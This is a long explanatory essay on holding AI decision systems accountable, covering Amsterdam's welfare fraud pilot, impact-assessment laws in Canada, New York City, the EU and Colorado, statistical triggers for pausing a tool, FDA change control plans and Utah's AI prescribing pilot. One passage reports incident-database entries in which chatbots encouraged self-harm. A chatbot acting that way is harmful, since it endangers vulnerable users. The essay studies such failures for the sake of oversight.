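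The journalists do not report that anyone expected the bias to turn against Dutch nationals, or the 20% gain in accuracy from internal tests to disappear in use. Both became clear only in the pilot. Hilde Weerts, a Dutch researcher on fairness in AI, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. If so, some applicants must experience discrimination before anyone can measure it, and the Participation Council had objected to that kind of experiment.

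The council's argument about proportionality did not depend on a forecast. If it is wrong to process everyone's data to catch the 3% who commit fraud, it would have been wrong even if the pilot had gone perfectly. The city could not answer this objection by testing the system, and the council had no power to require an answer.

Their advice changed the model, and in its summary the city gives citizen participation a "crucial role" in the model's development. But the city stopped the project twenty months after they had told it to, and mostly for reasons that arose from the pilot. The elected councillors had the authority to demand an explanation, but they heard of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was originally due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing councillors rather than asking them. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

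Once the pilot ended, the city went back to its caseworkers, even though its own test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times before the journalists published their story. The benefit recipients had also objected to bias among caseworkers, and Van der Vliet said they had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

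### Who could refuse

| Arrangement | When it applied | If the affected people objected |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian data agreements | While management was planning a system | Management had to hear them but could go ahead |
| German works councils | Before an employer introduced equipment capable of monitoring staff | The employer had to reach agreement or go to a board that could bind both sides |
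| Writers' 2023 contract | Before studios made much use of AI on scripts | A writer could refuse to use AI, and the guild could take a breach to arbitration |
| Writers' 2026 addition | When a studio licensed scripts for training | The studio had to discuss the licence but could keep it |
| Te Hiku's licence | Before anyone else used its recordings | Te Hiku could withhold them |
| Surveillance ordinances | Before a department bought or used the technology | Residents could speak, but only the elected council could refuse |
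| Amsterdam's Participation Council | During design | The city considered its advice and could go ahead |

Most of the people who could refuse had something to withhold, such as the scripts that studios needed or the speech that developers needed. Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology, told Fortune (2023) that he hoped the writers' deal would be a model for other creative industries. But few groups of workers can halt production for five months, and even the writers got less on AI in 2026, when many of them were out of work and their health fund needed money.

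People with this kind of power also use it mainly for themselves. The writers' contract does not give viewers a right to know whether AI wrote what they are watching, and a German works council has no duty to ask whether the insurer's software treats customers fairly. In the imagined city, the investigators' union might win strict limits on how the tool monitors its members while the tool keeps misjudging applicants.

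Welfare applicants can't strike, because withholding their applications would harm them more than the city. In Amsterdam, their interests prevailed when a politician feared criticism from other parties, soon after a similar scandal had brought down the national government. Such pressure is unreliable because it depends on public attention.

Works councils suggest a way to give applicants power even if they have nothing to withhold. German law forbids works councils to strike, but an employer needs their agreement or a board's ruling to use monitoring technology. A law could similarly require the city to agree terms with a claimants' panel before switching on its fraud tool. If they could not agree, a board with a neutral chair would decide. The panel might still lose, but the city would have to persuade someone other than itself that a flag justified holding back people's rent.

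## What have laws requiring assessment before use achieved?

Few laws give the people affected by an AI system a power like a works council's to delay it. More often, laws require the organisation that builds or buys the system to assess it before it is used. Canada requires this of its federal departments, and New York City requires an audit of some hiring tools. The European Union and Colorado passed broader laws in 2024, but the EU has postponed its law's main requirements and Colorado replaced its law before it applied. Evidence of results therefore comes almost entirely from Canada and New York City.

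### The model and its critics

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed a procedure for public agencies that borrows from environmental law. American federal agencies must publish a statement of a project's likely environmental effects before going ahead. These statements have a reputation for making agencies more attentive to environmental damage, though they have not stopped it.

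Under the proposal, an agency would first publish its definition of an automated decision system. The definition would need to be broad enough to include software that assigns children to schools, but not so broad that it covered a word processor's spell-checker and overwhelmed officials with paperwork. For each system it wanted to use, the agency would then disclose the purpose, assess the possible harms and explain how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running. The public could comment before the agency committed to the system. Anyone who found the assessment inadequate could go to an oversight body or a court, which could stop the agency from using the system. The agency would repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years.

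The procedure would apply however an agency obtained the system. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, so there was no purchase for the city council to notice. For systems that an agency does buy, Reisman and colleagues wanted vendors to waive trade secrecy over information such as test results. They reasoned that an agency should ask for this before signing, while it can still decline to buy.

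In this procedure, only the agency's own assessment is a forecast. Researchers with access to a running system could find harms the agency had missed, and the public could use that evidence to challenge the system at the next renewal.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, objected that assessments measure "impacts", which are only stand-ins for harms. For example, an environmental assessment estimates how much of a pollutant will enter a river, but it may never mention the harm, which is that people fall ill or lose their crops. Similarly, the city with the housing benefit tool might report that the tool wrongly flags 4% of cleaners and 3% of clerks. Those figures are easy to compare and to set limits on, but they leave out what happens to a cleaner whose rent is paid six weeks late.

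The organisation under assessment often chooses these measures itself. A company that commissions a study of its own effects on human rights also decides which findings to act on, so it is both the actor and the forum in Bovens's scheme. Metcalf and colleagues expect such companies to gradually define for themselves what the law means by an impact. They add that the people who suffer most tend to have the least influence over what an assessment counts.

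One of their examples is a 2018 study that Facebook commissioned of its role in Myanmar, where critics accused it of helping to spread hatred against the Rohingya minority. The study listed effects on rights such as security and privacy, including Facebook's possible failure to remove accounts that incited violence. It did not mention the refugee crisis, in which about 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh.

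This human rights study was made after the event, so it is only indirect evidence about assessing AI beforehand. It had some effect, since Facebook removed accounts linked to Myanmar's military after the study and a public outcry. But it shows that an assessor can follow the accepted method faithfully and still leave out the main harm. Metcalf and colleagues propose that affected people and several kinds of expert should agree on what to measure, and that a forum should have the power to demand changes. Agreement might improve the forecast, but only the forum's power would help if the agreed measures turned out to be wrong.

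### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019. It binds most federal departments and covers any system that makes a decision, or a related assessment, about a client. A tool that only flagged benefit claims for investigation would therefore probably be covered.

A department starts with an online questionnaire, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes. At the beginning of the design phase, a team answers 65 questions about risk, such as how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse them. The answers can add up to 169 points. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern precautions such as keeping an audit trail. If the team earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, it may take 15% off its risk score. The result, as a share of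 the maximum, puts the system on one of four levels. These were the main differences between the levels in the 2023 text of the directive:

| Level | Share of maximum risk score | Expert review before launch | Who may make the decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system alone | None |
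| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must make the final decision | The department's most senior official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must make the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Suppose a department's fraud tool scores 90 points for risk, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it on Level III. If the team also earns 62 points for precautions, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the tool drops to Level II. The department then no longer needs a person to make the final decision or its most senior official to approve the system. The team could earn those 62 points without earning any for consultation, because the other precautions are worth 67 of the 77 points available.

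Under the scoring rules, a team that does not know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for precautions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about. But for risks, a team with no idea how long the harm from a mistake would last gets the same score as one that knows it would be brief. A team may therefore face lighter duties because it has thought less about its system.

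The Government of Canada acknowledges that teams can't fully anticipate risks during development. It has them complete the questionnaire again just before launch, publish the result, and review it on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. Filling it in may also help a team imagine harms. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* found this benefit in a classroom that used this form and two others.

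Some of the directive's duties don't depend on the score. Every department must test its system for bias before launch, monitor the outcomes afterwards and tell people how to challenge a decision. If the software belongs to a private company, the government must keep the right to test it and to bring in outside auditors. A right like that might have helped the Australian applicant who could not find out how a private company's system had calculated rental subsidies. A department has to secure this right in the contract before it buys the software, but it doesn't have to predict what will go wrong.

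But the government mostly answers to itself. Departments write their own assessments and usually choose their own reviewers, and the Treasury Board decides what happens to those that break the rules. At Level IV the Board is a real forum with a veto. People whose claims a system handles can challenge decisions in their own cases, but they have no say in whether the department uses the system. Metcalf and colleagues report that Canadian critics considered a scored list of yes-or-no questions shallow accountability because departments did not have to explain how their systems worked. The government has since strengthened the rules on review. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that amendments in 2023 made departments publish both the assessment and the experts' findings before launch.

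#### How many departments comply?

Departments seem to have published few assessments. In April 2024 the Canadian Press reported on a register that Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, had compiled from news reports, parliamentary documents and requests for information. She had found 303 automated tools, nearly all federal, while the government's own collection held 18 assessments.

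These numbers don't give a compliance rate, which would require a list of every system that should have an assessment. Many of the tools probably play no part in decisions about clients, so the directive does not cover them. Some are older than the directive, and *SCITUS* (2026), which compares Canadian and American rules on AI, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

The government published its first register of federal AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Internal systems can still fall under the directive. For example, only investigators would use a fraud tool like the city's, but it would affect every applicant. The details the paper lists for each entry include the developer, the data sources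 and the main users, but not whether the department had completed an assessment.

Das and colleagues also found that the register has little information about how much discretion staff have, how they are trained or how uncertain the results are. They call this "visibility without contestability", because people can see that a system exists but learn little that would help them dispute what it does. The study covers what departments wrote in the register, so it can't show how they use the systems.

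### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias at least once a year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tools at least ten business days before using them.

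The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it would risk a lawsuit under older laws against discrimination.

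For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates.

The researchers could not say how many of the other 373 had broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and does not have to disclose that decision. An employer without an audit might use no such tool, might have concluded that the law does not apply, or might be ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider cannot tell which of the three is true. An employer whose audit went badly also has a reason to decide that its tool was never covered.

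In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reported on how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. The department mainly waited for complaints, and received two. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had also looked at 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases.

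Rejected candidates can complain only if they suspect that software was involved, and they are least likely to suspect it when the employer has broken the law by not telling them. Two complaints in two years are therefore as consistent with widespread violations as with compliance.

New York's Local Law 144 requires very little foresight, because an auditor measures what a tool has already done, for this employer or for others. This makes it a useful comparison with Canada's directive. Its weakness was that it let employers decide whether it applied to them, and the only body that could penalise them did little to check.

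### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers private companies as well as governments. It bans a few uses of AI, and most of its duties apply to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. The act's own list includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for benefits. If the imagined city were in the EU, its fraud tool would very probably be high-risk.

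The vendor would have to identify the tool's known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from predictable misuse. It would then have to reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It would repeat this risk management for as long as the tool was on the market, taking account of what it learned from real use. The vendor would also have to design the tool so that it kept logs automatically and a person could oversee it.

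Before selling the tool, the vendor would carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the tool met the act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and record-keeping. For most of the listed uses, including benefits, the vendor does this check itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles in Europe. Outside inspectors are involved mainly with some biometric systems, and with products such as medical devices that already need their approval. A company that follows official European technical standards can presume that it meets the requirements those standards cover, so what the act requires in practice depends largely on standards that committees write later.

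The city would then produce a fundamental-rights impact assessment. The act requires one from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The city would describe how and how often it planned to use the tool, which groups it might affect, what harm they might suffer and who would oversee the tool. It would also explain what it would do if the harm occurred, including how people could complain. It would send the results to a national regulator called the market surveillance authority and put a summary in a public database. The act encourages organisations to consult affected people but doesn't oblige them to.

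That assessment is mostly a forecast, but the part about complaints requires a city to set up a procedure for handling them. A city could satisfy the wording by promising only a general email address. If it gave claimants paid advisers and a hearing date, the procedure would also work for harms missing from the city's list.

Once the tool was in use, the vendor would have to collect and analyse data on its performance under a plan written beforehand. It would also have to report any serious incident it found to the regulator, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone had died. Serious incidents include severe harm to people's health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

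The deadline starts when the vendor establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. This might take an afternoon for a robot that injures a worker, but it could take years for the fraud tool, since even a million applicants might not be enough to show that the tool raised the rate of evictions. It is also unclear whether losing a rented flat would count as a serious incident, unless the tool had broken a law such as the ban on discrimination.

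The regulator's powers are much broader than the reporting rules. It can demand documents, order the vendor to correct the tool, and take the tool off the market. It can use these powers even if the vendor's forecast did not mention the problem. Anyone who believes a company has broken the act can complain to the regulator, and people can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

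### The 2026 amendment

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them. Stand-alone systems, such as the fraud tool, now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI built into regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The delay also covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the act's other duties for these systems, including incident reporting, will apply to few systems in practice until those dates.

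The official reason for the delay is that the EU was not ready. The technical standards, the alternative guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were all late. The EU expected that keeping the original date would significantly raise companies' costs and put effective enforcement at risk. In June the European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), presents the delay as a way to prevent legal uncertainty.

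The argument for delay is reasonable as far as it goes, because a small vendor can hardly show that its data are good enough if nobody has settled what good enough means. But people went on applying for jobs and benefits in the meantime, and the delay shifted the burden of the EU's unreadiness from companies to them. The EU could have postponed only the duties that needed technical standards, since a city can write down whom its tool will affect and how they can complain without a European standard.

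Critics attacked the amendment from both sides. In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package of changes to digital law as a retreat on fundamental rights. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only given itself more time. If she is right, companies may still have the same complaints in December 2027.

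#### Systems that arrive before the deadline

The act generally exempts systems that are already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that this exemption covers every copy of the same model. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, and might never have to meet them. The city's tool would have to comply by 2 August 2030, the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

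The exemption spares companies from redesigning finished products. But it rewards a vendor for launching early and then leaving its product unchanged, even if an update would make it fairer.

#### What else changed

| Subject | 2024 act | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental-rights assessment | Adds to any data protection assessment | May refer to the data protection assessment or reuse parts of it |
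| Plan for monitoring a system in use | The Commission would set a binding template | The Commission will publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2027 |
| Systems on the high-risk list that a vendor judges harmless | Vendor registers them with a summary of its reasons | Vendor still registers them, but without the summary |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Organisations must try to ensure a sufficient level | Organisations must take measures to support it |
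| Using data such as ethnicity to find bias | Allowed for vendors of high-risk systems, under strict conditions | Also allowed for organisations that use them, and for other systems |
| Documents for equality bodies and similar authorities | They could ask the company | They ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents if necessary |

The third change raises a problem similar to the one in New York. A vendor whose product is on the high-risk list can decide that it poses no significant risk, and so avoid most of the duties. The vendor must still write down its reasoning, and regulators can ask to see it, but the public no longer gets even a summary. The Commission had originally proposed to stop registering these vendors altogether. The compromise keeps the registration, so researchers can still count how many vendors have exempted themselves, which nobody could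 do in New York.

The change on sensitive data could strengthen accountability. A city can't easily find out whether its tool wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others if it isn't allowed to record people's ethnicity. The amendment doesn't require anyone to check for this, but it lets a city use sensitive data to do so where that is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. The city must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

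The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the general-purpose model they run on. The office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and make it preserve records. If a company refuses, the office can fine it for each day of delay. These powers are among the strongest in the act, and the office can use them without anyone having predicted a particular harm. Separate rules apply to the developers of the most capable models. Since 2 December 2026, the amendment has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or produce child abuse material.

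### Colorado's two laws

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of discrimination. Most deployers would also have had to run a programme to manage those risks and complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and companies that followed its procedures would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care.

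Supporters, including consumer groups, argued that people who are refused a job or a flat rarely know that software influenced the decision, and can hardly ever prove that the software was biased. They said the company could check for bias far more easily, so the law should require it to do so before using the software. Business groups replied that the duties were vague and expensive, especially for small firms, and that companies would struggle to comply with a different law in every state.

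The governor, Jared Polis, shared some of these worries and published a letter of reservations when he signed the law. He objected that the law departed from the usual approach to discrimination by looking at results regardless of intent, and he urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. They could not agree on the changes. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it.

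Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the 2024 law's duties to forecast, which were the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. It keeps versions of much of the rest, including the duties to tell people about the system, explain an unfavourable decision to them, let them correct wrong information and have a person look at the decision again.

There is a good argument for this choice. A duty to guard against foreseeable risks is weakest for harms that nobody foresaw, and companies' forecasts have missed many kinds of harm. The duty may also discourage a company from looking hard for risks, since a written record of a risk shows that the company knew about it. A right to human review helps an applicant whether or not anyone predicted the mistake. This right is also cheaper for a company that makes few mistakes, because the company pays for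 reviews only when people ask for them.

But individual rights are a poor way to find a pattern of errors. Suppose a landlord's screening software turns down 500 people, 60 of them because it misreads the income of anyone with two jobs. Ten of the 60 ask for a review and win. The landlord corrects those ten decisions, while the other 50 people look for somewhere else to live without asking for a review. Nobody has to check what the cases have in common, as an annual assessment might have forced the landlord to do. A tenants' organisation could check, but only if it heard about the cases.

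Neither law has been tested. The 2024 law never applied to anyone, and the later one has yet to start. The 2024 law is not evidence that impact assessments fail, since no company in Colorado ever had to make one under it. It shows only that a two-year delay between passing a law and starting its duties gives opponents time to change it.

### When nobody foresaw the problem

The duties in these laws divide roughly as follows:

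| Law | Duties that depend on a forecast | Powers and duties that last whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The questionnaire, and the level of duties that follows from it | Monitoring, a right to have a supplier's software audited, a way to challenge decisions |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Hardly any, since auditors measure past results | A new audit every year, notice to candidates |
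| EU AI Act | Risk management before sale, most of the fundamental-rights assessment | Logs, monitoring, incident reports, regulators' powers to inspect and withdraw |
| Colorado, 2024 | Duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments | Explanation, correction, appeal to a person |
| Colorado, 2026 | Hardly any | Notice, explanation, correction, human review |

The right-hand column matters if, for example, the city's overworked investigators begin to treat each flag as proof, which no assessment predicted. Under Canada's directive, a high score would have meant that a person had to make the final decision, but an investigator who signed without reading would formally meet that rule. The department's scheduled monitoring might show that investigators were clearing fewer people than before, but the department would interpret those figures itself and might conclude that the tool had improved.

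An annual audit like New York's would probably miss the problem, because it covers what the tool selects but not what people do next. The EU's logs would have a similar gap, since they record how the tool operates but not how long an investigator spends on a file. A European regulator could still demand the city's records and have the tool withdrawn, if somebody gave it a reason to look. Under a law like Colorado's new one, an applicant who asked for a review would have her file read by a second person. That might well save her rent, but each later applicant would also have to request a review.

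Under Reisman and colleagues' proposal, researchers could have examined the tool in use, and claimants could have taken the findings to court at the next renewal. In *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) suggest that an assessment law could give the public a right to see the documents and to contest both what the company wrote and what the regulator concluded. American courts often refuse to hear cases about harm from algorithms because they do not recognise the harm as one the law covers. With this right, a claimant could win by showing that the city had never checked how investigators used the flags, without having to prove that the tool had caused her to lose the flat.

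## How can arrangements made early catch effects that appear late?

All the laws just described could miss a change as ordinary as investigators reading files less carefully. An agreement about a single tool can be more specific than a law. It can say which numbers the city must collect, which result stops the tool and who has to stop it. The city's agreement might have these eight parts:

| Part | What the city agrees to do |
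|---|---|
| Baseline | Measure how often its staff wrongly flag applicants before the tool arrives |
| Logs | Record each flag, who read the file, how long they took and what they decided |
| Counts of exposure | Record everyone the tool assessed, including people it did not flag |
| Complaint route | Tell flagged applicants about the flag and whom to call |
| Trigger | Pause the tool if it wrongly flags more than 6% of applicants |
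| Person with power to stop | Name an official who must pause the tool, and a deputy |
| Staged release | Start in one district and expand only after a review |
| Expiry date | Switch the tool off after two years unless the claimants' panel agrees to renew it |

None of this requires the city to predict what the tool will do, but the city still has to guess which records people will want later.

### Records that nobody can recreate

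The baseline has to exist before launch, and logs and counts of exposure, such as miles driven, have to start on the first day. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn that information about a system's failures and use may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the beginning. Their paper offers an argument without new data, but its main example, self-driving cars, is a good one. American companies must report certain crashes to the national road safety regulator. A company whose cars drive ten times as far as a rival's will probably report more crashes even if its cars are safer, so crash reports are of little use for comparing safety without the miles driven. Researchers could compare Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers because Waymo had records of 7.14 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel.

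In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that a raw count of incidents combines how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and how readily anyone reports the harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The matching entries covered 2 conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from a few entries that each summarised many cases, so it does not show that chatbots became more dangerous.

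If complaints about the city's tool rise from 10 a month to 30, the tool may have got worse, the city may have used it on three times as many applicants, or an advice centre may have put up a poster about how to complain. The city can rule out a rise in applicants only if it kept count of them.

The agreement also has to specify how to identify wrong flags. Officials outside the investigation team could reread the flagged files without seeing the first decision. This would be better than counting the flags that investigators clear, because that count also falls if overworked investigators start treating every flag as proof. The officials should use the same method before and after launch, because a change of method could be mistaken for a change in the tool.

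The city could also leave a random 5% of applications with human staff for as long as it uses the tool. If a recession brings in thousands of people with complicated incomes, staff and tool will probably both make more mistakes, and comparing their error rates would show how much of the rise is due to the tool. The comparison would be slow, since a city with 20,000 applications a year would leave only 1,000 with staff. But those staff would still know how to do the job if the city had to switch the tool off.

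### Setting the alarm

The trigger suggested earlier, pausing the tool if investigators clear more than nine in ten flagged applicants, was arbitrary and relied on the investigators' own decisions. A baseline gives the city a better starting point. Suppose it finds that staff wrongly flag 4% of applicants, and agrees to pause the tool if it wrongly flags more than 6% of any batch of 1,000. (Developers of the most capable models set thresholds too, but mostly for what a model can do, whereas the city's trigger depends on what its tool has done.)

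Luck alone will move the figure a little from one batch to the next. The standard error measures how far it typically strays from the true rate:

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0062, or 0.62 percentage points

A result of 6% is 2 points above the baseline, or about 3.2 standard errors. If the tool were as accurate as the staff, only about one batch in 1,000 would reach the trigger. A city that checked 20 batches a year would have about a 2% chance each year of pausing such a tool.

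This assumes that the city knows the 4% precisely. If it estimated the baseline from only 1,000 old applications, the baseline would also have a standard error of 0.62 points, and 6% would be only about 2.3 standard errors above it. With 10,000 old applications, the baseline's standard error would shrink to about 0.2 points.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants are cleaners. For them the standard error is about 2 points, so 6% is only one standard error above the baseline and could easily be chance. The table shows how often a single batch would trip a 6% trigger, depending on the tool's true rate of wrongful flags:

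| True rate of wrongful flags | Trigger trips for 1,000 applicants | Trigger trips for 100 cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, same as staff | 0.1% of the time | 11% |
| 5% | 7% | 23% |
| 6% | 47% | 39% |
| 8%, twice as bad as staff | 99% | 70% |

For applicants as a whole, the trigger almost never stops a good tool, and it almost always catches a tool with twice the staff's error rate within a single batch. But for cleaners, it gives a false alarm about one time in nine and misses a doubling of the error rate three times in ten.

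The city can't solve this by watching only the overall figure. If the tool wrongly flagged 12% of cleaners and 4% of everyone else, the overall rate would be 4.8%, which probably wouldn't set off the trigger. The rate among cleaners would have to reach 24% before the overall rate reached 6%. The city could therefore keep its agreement while the tool wrongly flagged cleaners nearly six times as often as other people.

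Giving each group its own trigger would cause more false alarms. If the city divided each batch into ten groups of 100, the chance that at least one group tripped its trigger by luck would be about two in three. After a few false alarms, managers might stop taking them seriously. Waiting for 1,000 cleaners would make the figure for cleaners as reliable as the overall one, but it would take six months. If the tool's true rate for cleaners was 8%, it would wrongly flag about 80 of them in that time, 40 more than the staff would have.

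Hospitals face the same problem with small numbers. In *AEGIS* (2026), Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues tested software that raises an alarm when a hospital's patients no longer resemble those a model was trained on. They ran it on batches of patient data from the original hospital and from a different one. It raised no false alarms, but it reliably detected the different hospital only when a batch had about 500 patients. A small clinic might take years to see that many patients with a rare condition.

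The city could attach a milder consequence to weaker evidence. If the tool wrongly flags seven cleaners out of 100, the panel could read those seven files within a week, and the city would pause the tool only if the panel found a fault or later batches confirmed the rise. Reading the files may settle the matter faster than counting errors in more batches, because a mistake such as adding the same wages twice in all seven would be obvious without calculating a standard error.

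The threshold for pausing the tool also determines who bears the risk while its effects are uncertain. A cautious threshold costs the city money if a good tool is paused, but one that triggers a pause late leaves cleaners waiting for their rent money, so claimants should help set it.

### Complaints, and someone who has to act

A trigger for wrongful flags won't be set off by a letter nobody can understand or a telephone line nobody answers. Complaints can reveal problems that the city never thought to measure, but, as with New York City's hiring law, only if people know software was involved. The agreement could also require the panel to investigate whenever, for example, five people complain of the same fault, so that the city could not settle each case separately and leave the fault in place.

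Someone then has to act on what the alarms and complaints reveal. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe a method for checking a system in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. It starts by finding a named person for each role, from the leaders who approved the system to the people it affects. When they tried the method on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, they learned that three different teams had worked on it in turn. In a project like that, the only official who remembers the agreement may well have left by the time it is needed. The city should therefore assign the duty to a post, keep the holder's name up to date, and choose someone whose budget does not depend on the tool's savings.

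The official also needs something to switch to. Returning to a tool's previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, works only if that version is still sound. Afdideh and colleagues' software gives a separate result when an update fails its tests and the version in use is failing too. In that situation, the city would need people who could process applications by hand.

The panel also has to continue after launch. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, observes that even highly participatory projects often dissolve once a system is running, and control returns to whoever built or commissioned it. Its author works on a crisis-reporting system in Malawi, where travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows. The essay recommends treating such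 costs as running expenses, which for the city means paying for the panel as long as it pays for the tool.

### Medical devices that change by plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some arrangements of this kind in advance. A company that significantly alters a medical device normally needs a new authorisation. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a company can instead submit a plan for future changes to an AI device when it first applies. The plan sets out the changes the company intends to make, the methods and pass marks it will use to test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

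According to the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the policy, a company can later release a new version without another review if the change is on the list and the company follows the agreed methods and meets the pass marks. If the change is not on the list or fails a test, the company must work out whether it needs a new authorisation, which it usually does.

Fibresolve, an AI system that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has gone through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. Its developers also checked that it performed no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients. Fixing the targets beforehand meant nobody could lower them after seeing disappointing results.

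A change control plan requires the company to foresee its own changes but not all their effects, which would be much harder. But the plan does little about a device that stays the same while its patients or doctors change. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 devices with such plans and found that the public summaries included no continuous monitoring or preset triggers for retraining. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies include these in unpublished documents.

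The FDA also collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, but Afdideh and colleagues point out that a gradual decline in accuracy is not a reportable event. The manufacturer usually classifies the events it does report. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reclassify 1,841 reports about AI devices by type of event, and its classification differed from the manufacturer's in 119 of them. Four human reviewers then read the six disputed reports that involved a death. They all agreed that one report classified as an injury should have been classified as a death, and that three classified as deaths should have been classified as malfunctions. Errors in both directions suggest confusion more than concealment, but they are still a reason not to let the city's vendor decide alone what counts as a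 wrongful flag.

Change control plans are optional, and few companies have used them so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. It is therefore too early to say whether the plans make patients safer.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the damage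 a mistake can do.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months from launch unless the parties extend it. Under the agreement, Nolla must have a plan to monitor and minimise "both identified and potential risks". Nolla can't change its safety protocol unless every party signs, and its terms of service can't exclude liability for harm that the AI's output causes. Most of these terms would apply whatever went wrong.

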